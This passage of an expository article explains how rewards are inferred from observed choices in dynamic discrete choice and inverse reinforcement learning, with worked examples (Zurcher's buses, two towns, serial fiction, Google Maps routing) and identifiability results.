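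The model with β = 0.9999 fits better. If Zurcher had ignored the future, a difference in fit this large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand samples. The evidence is weaker for each group of buses separately, where the corresponding probability is 0.03 for the newer buses and 0.05 for the older ones. A replication, *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, found discrepancies in how Rust had processed the data. Resolving them changed the estimates modestly and barely changed the results of these tests.

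Rust's figures are in units of σ, but Zurcher also told him what replacements cost, an average of $8,062. If RC measures that cost, one unit is worth about $826, and the monthly cost of running a bus rises by about $2.17 for every 5,000 miles. Without a known price, Rust could have estimated only the ratio of the two costs from the choices.

Zurcher made only 60 replacements in the 8,156 months. Rust tried several shapes for the cost curve, including some that flatten out and some that turn sharply upward, and couldn't reject any of them. He preferred the straight line and a square-root curve partly because they were simple and matched what he knew about bus maintenance. He did reject the hypothesis that the same parameter values fit all the buses. Estimated separately, θ is 4.8 for the newer buses and 2.3 for the older ones, which is consistent with Zurcher replacing the newer buses' engines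 sooner although they cost more.

### Reading values from choice frequencies

The nested method has to solve the soft Bellman equation again for every trial value of θ, which is slow when there are many states. Hotz and Miller (1993) found a way round this, which Rawat and Rust explain in their survey. With σ = 1, dividing one softmax probability by another cancels the sum, and taking logarithms leaves

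ln π(a|s) − ln π(a′|s) = Q(s,a) − Q(s,a′)

The analyst can count how often people chose each action in a state, and the logarithms of those frequencies give the differences in value.

Suppose a bus company keeps engines of a certain age in 90% of months and replaces them in 10%. Then Q(keep) is greater than Q(replace) by ln(0.9/0.1) = ln 9, or about 2.2. This difference includes both immediate reward and discounted future value. Suppose the expected value of next month's state is 5 higher if the company replaces the engine than if it keeps it. If β is 0.9, this adds 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 to Q(replace) relative to Q(keep). Since Q(keep) is still 2.2 higher, the immediate reward for keeping must be 2.2 + 4.5 = 6.7 higher than for replacing. An analyst who ignored the future would estimate this difference as 2.2, about a third of the correct figure.

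The 5 can come from choice frequencies too. The softmax rule implies that V(s) = Q(s,a) − ln π(a|s) for any action a. In Rust's model a replaced engine starts again from zero whatever its old mileage, so Q(replace) is the same in every state. The difference in value between two states therefore depends only on how often the company replaces engines in each. If it replaces the old engines in 1 month out of 10 and nearly new ones in 1 month out of 1,500, a nearly new engine is worth ln 150, or about 5, more than an old one. (This assumes that one more month of driving hardly changes either frequency.)

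Most problems have no action that resets everything, but a similar shortcut works when the reward is a weighted sum of known features, r(s,a) = θ·f(s,a). For a bus, the features might be its mileage and whether it gets a new engine. The analyst estimates the policy and the transition probabilities from the records, and uses them to calculate the discounted total of each feature that would follow each action. These totals don't depend on θ, so the analyst calculates them only once. The analyst can then estimate θ with an ordinary regression for choices.

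The drawback is a less precise estimate. A company would need records of several thousand months with nearly new engines to measure a replacement rate of 1 in 1,500. With only 1,000 such months, it would probably see no replacements, and the method would have to take the logarithm of zero, which is minus infinity. Aguirregabiria and Mira (2002) reduced this problem by using the estimated reward to predict the choice frequencies, estimating the reward again from those predictions, and repeating. If their procedure converges, it gives the same estimate as maximising the likelihood of the choices with the nested method.

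### From feature matching to maximum entropy

Ng and Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning in 2000, partly to model how people and animals learn and partly to supply a reward for programs to be trained on. According to Rawat and Rust, Ng and Russell looked for a reward function under which the expert's behaviour beats every alternative by a clear margin. Ziebart and colleagues (2010) objected that real experts are sometimes inconsistent or wrong, and that the features always leave out something the expert cared about.

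Abbeel and Ng (2004) showed that a program could imitate an expert by matching feature counts, which are the discounted totals of each feature along the expert's recorded path. For a driver, the features might be minutes, kilometres and left turns. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the total reward for a journey is the same weighted sum of the feature counts. Two policies with the same average counts therefore earn the same total reward on average, whatever the weights are. But many policies can match the expert's counts, including the best policies for many different weights.

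Ziebart and colleagues' method, maximum causal entropy, finds the most random policy that matches the counts, so that it assumes no more regularity in the person's behaviour than the data require. It measures randomness by entropy, which in one state is −Σ π(a|s) ln π(a|s). This is zero if the person always does the same thing and largest if every action is equally likely. One Lagrange multiplier for each feature enforces the match. These multipliers are the reward weights θ, and the resulting policy is the softmax rule with the soft Bellman equation.

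The algorithm starts with a guess at θ and solves the soft Bellman equation to get a policy. It then works out the average feature counts that this policy would produce and changes each weight in proportion to

(expert's average count) − (model's average count)

Suppose two roads lead to work, one taking 20 minutes and the other 24, and time is the only feature. Three quarters of drivers take the faster road, so the average journey is 21 minutes. With a weight of zero, the model predicts that half the drivers take each road, for an average of 22 minutes. The observed average minus the predicted average is −1, so the algorithm makes the weight on a minute negative. The weight settles at about −0.27, where the model also predicts an average of 21 minutes.

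An econometrician would get the same number from the choice frequencies. Drivers choose the faster road three times as often as the slower one, so its reward is higher by ln 3, or about 1.1. Dividing this by the 4 minutes saved gives 0.27 per minute.

This agreement holds on any road map where each turn leads to a known place and there is no discounting. Under the softmax rule, ln π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s), where Q(s,a) is here r(s,a) + V(s′). When these terms are summed along a route, each V(s′) cancels with the V(s) of the next step, so the log-probability of the route is its total reward minus V at the start. The gradient of the total reward with respect to θ is the route's feature counts, and the gradient of V at the start is the model's average counts. The gradient of the log-likelihood is therefore the difference between the two, which the maximum-entropy algorithm also uses to update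 θ, so both methods stop at the same θ.

Rawat and Rust present maximum likelihood and feature matching as equivalent in general. When rewards are discounted or transitions are random, both methods still estimate the same θ if the model is right, but they can give somewhat different estimates from a limited sample. The ordinary likelihood weights every decision equally, while discounted feature counts give less weight to later ones.

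### What the randomness means

In the econometric model, choices vary because of shocks that the decision maker saw, so each choice was the best one at the time. In the maximum-entropy model, the decision maker chooses at random and values the randomness for its own sake, receiving a bonus of σ times the entropy in each state. Rawat and Rust see no economic reason why anyone would want this. Kang proves that the two models give the same values, policy and distribution of records when their scales match, so no amount of such data could distinguish them.

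Ramachandran and Amir (2007) interpreted the variation as error in their Bayesian version of inverse reinforcement learning. The person chooses by softmax over values from the ordinary Bellman equation, which are calculated as if the person would make no more mistakes. This model gives slightly different probabilities from the other two.

The interpretation of the shocks matters to anyone who acts on the estimate. Suppose Zurcher tends to replace engines when a service bay is free. A program that replaced engines at random, with the same frequency at each mileage, would match his records but lose the benefit of his timing. A program that followed his estimated reward without the shocks would replace every engine at one fixed mileage. This might be an improvement if his choices varied because of carelessness, but if they varied because of the service bays, the program would need data on when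 a bay was free.

The reason a driver's choices vary also matters for measuring welfare. Suppose the city opens a second road exactly as good as the first. Under the soft Bellman equation, having both roads is worth σ ln 2 more than having one. This makes sense if each road suits the driver better on some days, but a driver who picks between them carelessly gains nothing.

### Problems with too many states

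Rust's model had 90 states. A model with ten variables that each take ten values would have ten billion, too many to solve for one by one. The analyst may also not know the transition probabilities. Newer methods use neural networks or other approximations, and many learn directly from sampled transitions.

Adversarial methods train two networks against each other. In generative adversarial imitation learning (Ho and Ermon, 2016), one network learns to distinguish the expert's recorded actions from those of a second network, which learns to produce actions that the first can't distinguish from the expert's. The second network needs an environment to practise in, but nobody has to specify the transition probabilities. After training, it visits the same states and takes the same actions about as often as the expert did. Those frequencies depend on the environment as well as on what the expert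 wants, so the signal the second network learned from may be useless in a different environment.

Fu, Luo and Levine (2018) tried to separate the two by giving the distinguishing network a fixed structure:

g(s,a) + βh(s′) − h(s)

g is meant to capture the reward, while h accounts for how promising each state is in the training environment. Rawat and Rust describe a test in which researchers disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot. The version trained by imitation failed completely, but the one trained on g learned to crawl. The proof that g recovers the reward applies only when transitions involve no chance and the reward doesn't depend on the action, so it doesn't cover most economic problems.

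Lee, Sudhir and Wang (2026) applied the method to readers of serial fiction, whose reward depends on whether they pay for the next chapter. They assumed that a reader who stops gets a reward of zero from then on, which fixes the level of the other rewards. The state included the text of the chapters. In their simulations, the publisher earned more by giving away weaker chapters and charging for the most engaging ones.

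Adusumilli and Eckardt (2025) adapted Hotz and Miller's shortcut. It needs R(s,a), the discounted total of a feature that follows an action, which satisfies

R(s,a) = f(s,a) + β E[R(s′,a′)]

The usual approach is to estimate the transition probabilities and use them to calculate the expectation. Adusumilli and Eckardt instead use the next state and action in each record, which average out to the expectation over many records. This is temporal-difference learning, a standard technique in reinforcement learning. They approximate R by a weighted sum of chosen functions, so a single matrix calculation gives the weights. They then estimate θ from the choices, correcting for errors in R. When the analyst knows the right form for the transition probabilities, the nested method makes better use of the data. Adusumilli and Eckardt expect their method to do better when the transitions are complicated.

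Methods that minimise squared errors can learn the wrong values when they use single records. Suppose an action has no immediate reward and leads with equal chance to a state worth 0 or a state worth 10, with β = 0.9. The correct Q is 4.5, but each record implies either 0 or 9, so even the correct Q has a squared error of 20.25. A network can reduce this error by valuing the two next states more similarly than it should, so minimising the error favours wrong values.

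GLADIUS, a method by Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025), uses one network to estimate Q and another to estimate the expected value of the next state. The second network lets the method subtract the part of the squared error that comes from chance. GLADIUS fits the recorded choices while penalising values that violate the soft Bellman equation, then recovers the reward as Q minus β times the expected next value. It needs an anchor action, whose reward the analyst already knows in every state, because many reward functions fit the same choices.

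In a lecture note, Kang presents this approach as fixing problems that both traditions had inherited, although Kang is one of its inventors. The proof that GLADIUS converges to the right answer assumes that the networks can represent the true values. Like the other methods that skip the transition probabilities, GLADIUS also assumes that people's expectations matched what usually happened. An analyst who wants to predict behaviour in a changed environment still needs a model of that environment.

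### Route choice in Google Maps

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, Abueg and colleagues, 2023) describes the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of. The states are about 200 million road segments, and the actions are the turns between them. The researchers estimated a reward function with 360 million parameters from about 110 million recorded trips, and reported routes 16 to 24% better than before.

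Estimating a reward has a practical advantage here over copying drivers directly, because a copied policy would need separate instructions for every destination. With a reward function, Google can calculate one number for each piece of road, store the numbers, and use an ordinary route-finding program to get the best path between any two places.

Barnes and colleagues combined the competing models of randomness in one method, in which a driver follows the maximum-entropy model for the first few road segments and then takes the single best path to the destination. With no random segments, the method becomes a version of the old margin approach, with one it becomes the Bayesian version, and with no limit it becomes maximum entropy. The method gave the most accurate routes with ten random segments, and trained 70% faster than maximum entropy. They suggest that people may consider many alternatives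 nearby and only roughly plan the rest of the journey.

The improvement of 16 to 24% is a relative increase in the share of trips where the recommended route exactly matched the one the traveller took. The baseline was the fastest predicted route with hand-set penalties for features such as U-turns and unpaved roads. The 16% is for driving worldwide, where exact matches rose from 42.8% to 49.6%, or about 7 percentage points. The 24% is for mopeds and other two-wheelers in the study's test cities, where matches rose from 44.8% to 55.6%. The study had no worldwide data for these vehicles, so its abstract and Rawat and Rust are wrong to describe the 24% as global. The hand-set penalties didn't help for two-wheelers, since the fastest route alone matched 45.1% of their trips.

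An exact match is a demanding test, because a route that differs by one side street counts as a complete failure. The average overlap between the recommended and actual routes worldwide rose only from 69.1% to 72.1%. Neither measure shows that travellers arrived sooner or were happier with their journeys. The trips also came from people using Google's navigation, who had already been shown a suggested route, so their choices partly reflect the existing system.

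Very little of the gain came from the new algorithm. In the test cities it matched only about 0.2 percentage points more trips than the next-best method of inverse reinforcement learning, a difference that could be due to chance. The form of the reward mattered much more. For driving in those cities, the hand-made baseline matched 42.7% of trips. A learned weighted sum of road features matched 45.5%, and a reward that combined a neural network with a separate number for each piece of road matched 50.3%.

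Those separate numbers account for nearly all of the 360 million parameters, and some of them correct errors in the map. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, which was never closed. Drivers kept using the road, so the program learned a large positive reward for that stretch, which cancelled the penalty for private property. This gives people the right route, but a planner who interpreted the reward as a preference would wrongly conclude that drivers especially like that stretch of road.

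## What choices cannot reveal about the reward

A reward function can predict every choice correctly and still be wrong about what people want. On the gated road in Nottingham, this happened because the map was wrong. It can also happen when the map is perfect, the records are unlimited and everyone follows the softmax model exactly. Choices show how actions compare in total value, which combines the immediate reward with the value of wherever the action leads, and many different reward functions produce the same comparisons.

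### Two rewards with the same choices

Suppose people in town A decide each day whether to stay or to move permanently to town B. The reward is 0 for staying in A, −1 for moving, and 0.8 for each day in B. Let β be 0.9 and σ be 1. Being in B is worth 0.8 / (1 − 0.9) = 8, so moving there is worth −1 + 0.9 × 8 = 6.2. The soft Bellman equation gives a value of 6.9 for A, so staying is worth 0.9 × 6.9, which is also about 6.2. About half the people still in A therefore leave each day.

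Now take any function h that assigns a number to each state, and change the reward to

r_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + β E[h(s′)] − h(s)

where E is the average over the next states that the action can lead to. Let h(A) = 0 and h(B) = 10. The reward for going becomes −1 + 9 − 0 = 8, and a day in B now pays 0.8 + 9 − 10 = −0.2. Staying in A still pays 0. Being in B is worth −2 under the new reward, so going is worth 8 + 0.9 × (−2) = 6.2, exactly as before, and half the people still leave. The original reward describes people who dislike the journey and like B. The altered one describes people who love the journey and slightly dislike B.

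This works for every h. To prove it, guess that the altered reward lowers the value of each state by h(s), from V(s) to V(s) − h(s). The value of an action is then

r(s,a) + βE[h(s′)] − h(s) + βE[V(s′) − h(s′)] = Q(s,a) − h(s)

because the two terms in h(s′) cancel. Every action in state s has lost the same amount, h(s). The softmax rule depends only on differences between actions, so the choice probabilities stay the same. Lowering every Q in a state by h(s) also lowers V(s) by h(s), which confirms the guess. The soft Bellman equation has only one solution, so this must be it. Kang gives this proof in full, and the same steps work for the ordinary Bellman equation.

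No other change to the reward leaves the softmax probabilities the same. Since ln π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s), any reward that produces the policy π must satisfy

r(s,a) = ln π(a|s) + V(s) − βE[V(s′)]

If two rewards produce the same π, subtracting one reward's equation from the other's cancels ln π and leaves the alteration above, with h equal to the difference between the two value functions.

The alteration has the same form as the intermediate rewards that Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved could not change the best policy. The same fact makes it harder to infer the reward. Kang reports that Magnac and Thesmar (2002) proved that in dynamic discrete choice, two rewards that give the same choice probabilities must differ in this way, provided β and the transition probabilities are the same. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved the corresponding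 result for maximum entropy. They showed that for any values V, exactly one reward produces both V and the observed policy.

Counting the unknowns also explains the result. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find. The probabilities in each state must sum to 1, so the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, and n rewards remain undetermined. Harold Zurcher's buses had 90 mileage intervals and two actions, which makes 180 rewards and only 90 replacement probabilities. Observing him for longer would measure those probabilities more precisely but still leave 90 rewards undetermined.

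### When the trip becomes unreliable

An analyst can use any of these rewards to predict what people will do in the same environment. But the rewards can give different predictions when the environment changes, which is the case the Lucas critique concerns.

Suppose the trip to B now fails half the time, leaving the traveller in A at the end of the day. The true reward for going is still −1, whether or not the trip succeeds, but an analyst who estimated it as 8 under the old conditions still uses 8. The average of h over the next state is now 5, not 10, so the harmless addition would be 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, but the analyst's estimate still includes 9. Because of the extra 4.5, the analyst predicts behaviour as if the reward for going were −1 + 4.5 = 3.5.

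The reward of 8 includes 9 for arriving in B, which is later offset by a deduction of 1 for each day the traveller lives there. A traveller whose trip fails keeps the 9, avoids the deductions, and can collect another 9 the next day. The analyst therefore predicts that an unreliable service will raise the share of people in A who set out each day from 50% to 74%. The share actually falls to 46%.

This is consistent with Ng, Harada and Russell's theorem, which covers every environment, because the rewards in that theorem can depend on the state the person actually reaches, as Cao and colleagues explain. With such rewards, a traveller whose trip failed would not receive the advance. The analyst has only the total of 8 and can't tell from the choices how much of it depends on arriving.

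The reward r(s,a) = ln π(a|s), the logarithm of how often people chose action a in state s, fits any record of choices. To see why, suppose that every state has a value of 0. Then Q(s,a) = ln π(a|s), and the softmax rule turns these values back into π(a|s). The probabilities in each state sum to 1, so the value of the state is ln 1 = 0, as supposed. Rawat and Rust call this a trivial estimator. It differs from the true reward by βE[V(s′)] − V(s), where V is the value function under the true reward, so it is right only if that term is zero everywhere.

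| Reward function | Stay in A | Go to B | Day in B | Leave A now | Set out if half of trips fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0 | −1 | 0.8 | 50% | 46% |
| Altered with h(B) = 10 | 0 | 8 | −0.2 | 50% | 74% |
| Logarithm of the policy | −0.69 | −0.69 | 0 | 50% | 50% |

If the logarithm of the policy is used as the reward, every state has a value of 0, wherever the actions lead. This reward therefore predicts that people will behave exactly as before, however the transition probabilities change. An analyst could get the same prediction from a program that copies behaviour, without estimating a reward.

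### A known reward for one action

To choose among these rewards, an analyst has to add something that the records don't contain. The usual addition in economics is the reward of an anchor action, which the analyst might take to be 0 in every state. For that action, the softmax rule and the soft Bellman equation together give

V(s) = −ln π(anchor|s) + βE[V(s′) | s, anchor]

which contains no unknown reward. The analyst solves it for V, uses the choice frequencies to get the value of every action, and subtracts the discounted future value to get each reward. Kang credits Magnac and Thesmar with the proof that this gives a single answer.

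In the two-town example, staying is the anchor. Half the people in A stay each day, and −ln ½ is 0.69, so V(A) = 0.69 + 0.9V(A), which gives V(A) = 6.9. Staying is therefore worth 0.9 × 6.9 = 6.2, and so is going, because it is equally common. If the analyst knows that the reward for a day in B is 0.8, then B is worth 8, and the reward for the trip is 6.2 − 0.9 × 8 = −1, which is correct.

But suppose the analyst sets the reward for staying to 0 in both towns, a common convention. B is then worth 0, and the estimated reward for the trip is 6.2. The fit is still perfect, but the analyst now predicts that 70% of people will set out each day under the unreliable service, when the true figure is 46%.

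If the anchor's true reward isn't 0, the estimates are the true rewards altered by a particular h, where h(s) is the discounted total the person would receive by taking the anchor action forever, starting from state s. When that total is the same in every state, all the estimates are wrong by the same constant, which does no harm. The total was 0 in A and 8 in B, so the errors mattered.

Kang describes the anchor as a normalization rather than a restriction, because a model with the anchor can still fit any pattern of choices. Rawat and Rust call the assumption "far from innocuous". Both descriptions are accurate, but Rawat and Rust's matters more for predicting behaviour in a new environment. Because an anchor never worsens the fit, a good fit is not evidence for it. In medicine, the natural anchor would be withholding treatment. Setting its reward to 0 in every state would mean that a day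 without treatment is as good for a patient in septic shock as for one who is ready to go home.

*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) shows that the analyst can use the average reward in each state under some reference policy instead of the known reward of one particular action. This average could come from a separate dataset that records rewards, such as a company's accounts from a period when it followed a fixed rule. That seems better than setting one action's reward by convention, as long as the accounts measure what the decision maker cares about.

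### Readers who can stop

In some settings people can leave for good, which makes an assumption about the value of leaving more plausible. In their study of serial fiction, Lee, Sudhir and Wang assumed that readers who stop get a reward of zero from then on. Without that assumption, the adversarial method can't separate the cost of the next chapter from the pleasure of continuing the story, because the reward depends on what readers do.

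With that assumption, stopping has a value of 0 at every point in the story, so the value of reaching a chapter is −ln of the share of readers who stop there. In an invented example, 90% of readers continue at chapter 5 and 95% of those continue at chapter 6. Reading chapter 5 is then worth ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.2 in total, and arriving at chapter 6 is worth −ln 0.05 = 3.0. With β at 0.9, the reward for chapter 5 itself is 2.2 − 0.9 × 3.0 = −0.5, which means readers put up with a weak chapter because they want the next one.

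In Lee, Sudhir and Wang's simulations, the publisher did better by giving this kind of chapter away. According to Rawat and Rust, the simulations also suggest that free access can lead readers who are willing to pay a lot to buy more later, because it gets them through the weaker episodes.

The assumption can still fail if, for example, chapter 5 ends on a cliffhanger and stopping before chapter 6 frustrates readers, giving them a reward of −1. Few readers would then stop there, both because chapter 6 is good and because stopping is unpleasant. Arriving at chapter 6 is worth 2.0 instead of 3.0, so the reward for chapter 5 is 2.2 − 0.9 × 2.0 = +0.4 instead of −0.5. A publisher who ignored the frustration would give away a chapter that readers enjoy. If stopping were worth the same amount at every point, for instance because readers always switched to an equally good novel, the error would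 be a harmless constant.

### Limits on the form of the reward

Another approach is to assume that the reward depends only on the state, so every action available in a state has the same immediate reward. This rules out most choices of h, because βE[h(s′)] usually differs between actions. Kang states that the reward is identified up to a constant exactly when, for every h that isn't constant, there is some state in which the average h(s′) differs between actions.

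The condition fails when the state has a part that no action affects. Nothing a commuter does changes whether tomorrow is Sunday, so her choices can't show how much she likes Sundays.

Even when the condition holds, the assumption that the reward depends only on the state may be wrong. In the two towns, the logarithm of the policy gives staying and going the same reward of −0.69. Up to an added constant, this is the only state-dependent reward that fits the choices. An analyst who made the assumption would conclude that the trip does not reduce the reward and would predict no change in choices when the trip becomes unreliable. Most economic decisions involve prices or effort, so their rewards depend on the action.

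Kang lists four conditions for the adversarial method of Fu, Luo and Levine: this assumption, deterministic transitions, sufficiently connected states, and training that reaches its exact theoretical end point. At that end point, the network has learned ln π(a|s), which the analyst could have calculated from the choice frequencies. Splitting it into a reward and a value is a separate step, and if any of the four conditions fails, the ambiguity returns.

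Analysts more often assume a formula with a few unknown numbers. Rust's straight-line version had only two, but a weaker assumption in his model, that replacing an engine costs the same at every mileage, was enough. After a replacement the bus starts again from zero, so an alteration would change the replacement reward by a constant minus h(x), where x is the old mileage. That leaves the cost the same at every mileage only if h is constant. With β fixed and c(0) set to zero, Rust could therefore have let the running cost take any shape and still have had a single answer.

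(Kang gives replacement as an example of an anchor action whose reward is known in advance, but Rust estimated it.)

The cost of replacement might vary with mileage, for example if a badly worn engine had less scrap value. A formula can also be so restrictive that some patterns of choice don't fit it, which gives the analyst a chance of finding out that it is wrong. An anchor action alone is compatible with every pattern of choice, so the analyst can't find out from the choices whether it is wrong.

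### The same people in two environments

An analyst with records from two environments may not need to know the reward of any action. Cao and colleagues prove that the policies observed in the two environments determine the reward up to a constant if both come from people with the same reward and the environments differ enough in their transition probabilities or discount factors. Roughly, the environments differ enough if adding a constant is the only change to the reward that leaves behaviour unchanged in both.

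Suppose the analyst observes people in A before and after the trip becomes unreliable. At first 49.8% set out each day, and later 45.9%. The analyst can set the reward for staying in A to 0, since this only uses up the constant. The formula for V then gives A a value of 6.90 before the change and 6.14 after it, and the choice frequencies give going a value of 6.20 and then 5.36. This leaves two equations:

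r(go) + 0.9V(B) = 6.20

r(go) + 0.45V(B) + 0.45 × 6.14 = 5.36

The solution is V(B) = 8 and r(go) = −1, up to rounding. The analyst has recovered the value of B and the reward for the trip without assuming either.

The estimate is sensitive to measurement errors, though. If the analyst measured the second share as 46.9%, one percentage point too high, the estimated reward for the trip would be −0.75 instead of −1. If 10% of trips had failed instead of half, the true share would have dropped only to 49.3%, and the same one-point error would change the estimate from −1 to +1. Cao and colleagues warn that the two environments have to differ enough to give stable estimates, not just enough to satisfy the theorem.

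People must also want the same things in both environments and know how each one works. Travellers who haven't heard about the failures will keep setting out at the old rate, and the analyst will mistake this for a preference. If the two groups consist of different people, their choices may differ partly because their tastes do. Rawat and Rust call it a luxury to be able to run experiments that show how the same people behave in different environments. With a third environment, the analyst can check the estimate from the first two.

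### How much people care about the future

All these calculations took the discount factor β as given. But if the reward is the logarithm of the policy, every state is worth 0, so β has no effect and the reward fits the choices whatever its value. Choices alone therefore can't show whether someone looks ahead. For this reason, Van der Laan and colleagues, like most researchers, treat β as known.

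Rust's evidence that Zurcher looked ahead came from comparing two models with the same simple cost curve. If Rust had allowed a separate running cost for each of the 90 mileage intervals, both models would have fitted the replacement probabilities perfectly. The comparison is therefore evidence that Zurcher looked ahead only if the running cost of a bus rises in roughly the simple way Rust assumed.

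Rawat and Rust cite Abbring and Daljord (2020) for a way to learn β, the weight people give to the future, from their choices. The method requires restrictions on the reward and the assumption that people's expectations are accurate. Abbring and Daljord consider restrictions under which two situations have the same current reward but different futures. If people behave differently in the two, the future must be the reason, and the size of the difference shows how large β is.

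Suppose a publisher picks readers at random and tells half of them at chapter 5 that chapter 6 will be free. Chapter 5 and its price are the same for everyone. Among readers promised the free chapter, 90% continue at chapter 5 and 95% at chapter 6. Among the others, 83% and 90% do. If stopping is worth 0, continuing at chapter 5 is worth 2.20 to the first group and 1.59 to the second, a difference of 0.61. Reaching chapter 6 is worth 3.00 and 2.30, a difference of about 0.69. The current reward is the same for both groups and cancels out, so β is 0.61 / 0.69, or about 0.88.

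The calculation is this easy because stopping has a known value, so the analyst can work out the value of chapter 6 without knowing β. In most problems V depends on β too, so the equation may have several solutions. Abbring and Daljord found that a restriction of this kind reduces the possible discount factors to a finite set, but not always to one. The method also assumes that readers believe the publisher's promise. If nobody did, both groups would behave alike at chapter 5, and the analyst would estimate β as 0 and conclude that readers never think ahead.

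### Predictions that need no unique reward

Some predictions are the same under every reward function that fits the observed choices, so an analyst who needs only those predictions can skip the remedies. Rawat and Rust credit Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021) and van der Laan and colleagues with showing that such predictions exist.

One of these questions is how much better one policy is than another in the existing environment, judged by the decision maker's own reward. Altering the reward by h lowers the value of every policy by the same amount, the average of h over the starting states, so the differences between policies don't change. In A, under the true reward, leaving at once is worth 6.2 and staying for ever is worth 0 (ignoring the random shocks). With the logarithm of the policy as the reward, leaving at once is worth −0.69 and staying for ever is worth −0.69 / (1 −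 0.9) = −6.9. Both values are wrong, but they still differ by 6.2. Van der Laan and colleagues use this to compare policies, with confidence intervals, without first determining the true reward. If the choices are a doctor's, the comparison is based on the doctor's reward, not the patient's.

Analysts can also predict what people will do when an option disappears. Suppose that each day 50% of the people in A stay, 40% leave for B by train and 10% leave by bus, and then the railway closes. Solving the soft Bellman equation again without the train, with β still at 0.9, gives the bus a 42% share. Rescaling the old frequencies would give it only 10 / 60, or 17%, because that ignores how staying in A has become less attractive now that there will be no train tomorrow either. The logarithm of the old policy can serve as the reward in this calculation, and any other reward that fits the choices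 gives the same 42%. The figure depends on the softmax model being right.

The same is true when a known amount is added to the reward for an action. If the fare to B rises by 1, the true reward for going falls from −1 to −2, and the altered one falls from 8 to 7. The two rewards still differ by the same h, so they predict the same behaviour. An analyst can predict the pump owner's response to a grant for early replacement in the same way, but needs to convert the grant from money into the units of the reward. Rust could do this for Zurcher because he knew what a replacement cost in dollars.

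Predictions can fail, however, when the reward for one action changes proportionally. If the cost of the trip doubles, the true reward again becomes −2. But an analyst who believes the reward for going is 8 would double it to 16 and predict behaviour as if the true reward were 7. As van der Laan and colleagues point out, predictions of behaviour under new transition probabilities or a new discount factor generally fail too.

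An analyst who isn't sure which group a prediction belongs to can alter the estimated reward with a few different functions h and recompute the prediction each time. If the predictions differ, as they did for the unreliable trip (46%, 74% and 50%), they depend on the assumption used to select the reward, and the analyst has to defend that assumption with evidence from outside the records.

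## When the assumed model of the decision maker is wrong

The forecast that 42% of the people in A will take the bus once the railway closes depends on the softmax rule. Any estimate of rewards from choices needs some rule that connects rewards with actions. But people misjudge odds, give in to temptation and act on things nobody recorded. An analyst whose rule leaves these out will mistake their effects for preferences.

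### What Occam's razor can't settle

Suppose a father loses every game of chess to his small daughter. We can't tell from the record of his moves whether he is a weak player trying to win or a skilled one losing on purpose.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how general this problem is. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, the process that turns a reward into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. An analyst who watches for long enough learns the policy π, but must then find R from p(R) = π without knowing p.

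The argument begins with the fact that every reward fits every policy, because the planner could be one that ignores the reward and follows π regardless. Some of the explanations that fit are also very simple. Let R_π be a reward of 1 for whatever action the person actually takes in each state and 0 for any other action. Then all three of these people behave identically:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
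| Rational: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | R_π |
| Anti-rational: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −R_π |
| Fixed rule: follows π whatever the reward | 0 for everything |

The father's moves also fit the opposite explanation, that he wants to lose. Suppose he wants to win but plans clumsily, with planner p and reward R. Define −p as the planner that does with any reward what p would do with the negative of that reward. A father with planner −p and reward −R would make exactly the same moves.

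Scientists usually choose among theories that fit the data by preferring the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that produces them. Any pair that fits also produces π, since one only has to apply the planner to the reward, so no pair can be much simpler than π itself. Each pair in the table adds only a few lines to a program for π, which puts all three close to the minimum. Turning the true pair into its mirror image also takes very little code. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish what a person wants from the exact opposite. (This assumes a reasonable programming language, because one could invent a language in which the true pair has the shortest name.)

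Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true pair is much more complex than the three in the table, so a preference for simplicity would select against it. A correct planner has to include every bias in the right amount. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, so a description of someone's biases needs information that isn't in π. The problem remains even if the conjecture is false, because the true pair and its mirror image are still about equally simple.

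Observing the same people in two environments doesn't help here, although it did when the softmax rule was correct. The policy π already specifies what the person would do in every situation, and all these pairs reproduce it.

### Assumptions that restore an answer

People judge each other's aims all the time, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others want and how rational they are, and that these assumptions did not come from observation alone. An analyst needs to supply similar assumptions, and the question is how few are enough.

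Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a fairly modest assumption about the decision maker is enough for some purposes. Suppose that in every state the person takes the best action most often and every other action at least occasionally. An analyst can then wrongly assume softmax choice over the ordinary Bellman values and still find a reward with the same best policies as the true one, as long as the discount factor and transition probabilities are right. For example, a driver might take the best of three roads 50% of the time, the second-best 10% and, out of habit, the worst 40%. The analyst would rank the worst road above the second-best but would still identify the best one.

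This guarantee is of limited use because, if the best action is always the most common, the analyst can find the best policy by looking up the most common action in each state, without estimating a reward. Skalse and Abate also show that the guarantee doesn't carry over to new transition probabilities or a new discount factor, and predicting behaviour under new conditions was a main reason for estimating the reward. The assumption also rules out a person who usually makes the same mistake, such as the father if he is really trying to win.

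Another option is to look at how the person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, he bets confidently, and she calls. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to him, believe from his confidence that he has the better hand, and call so that he wins a large pot. The two rewards are exact opposites here. If Alice were a computer program, an analyst could check whether her decision used the cards or Bob's behaviour. That would work only if the program's variables meant what their names suggest, and the parts of a human brain have no such labels.

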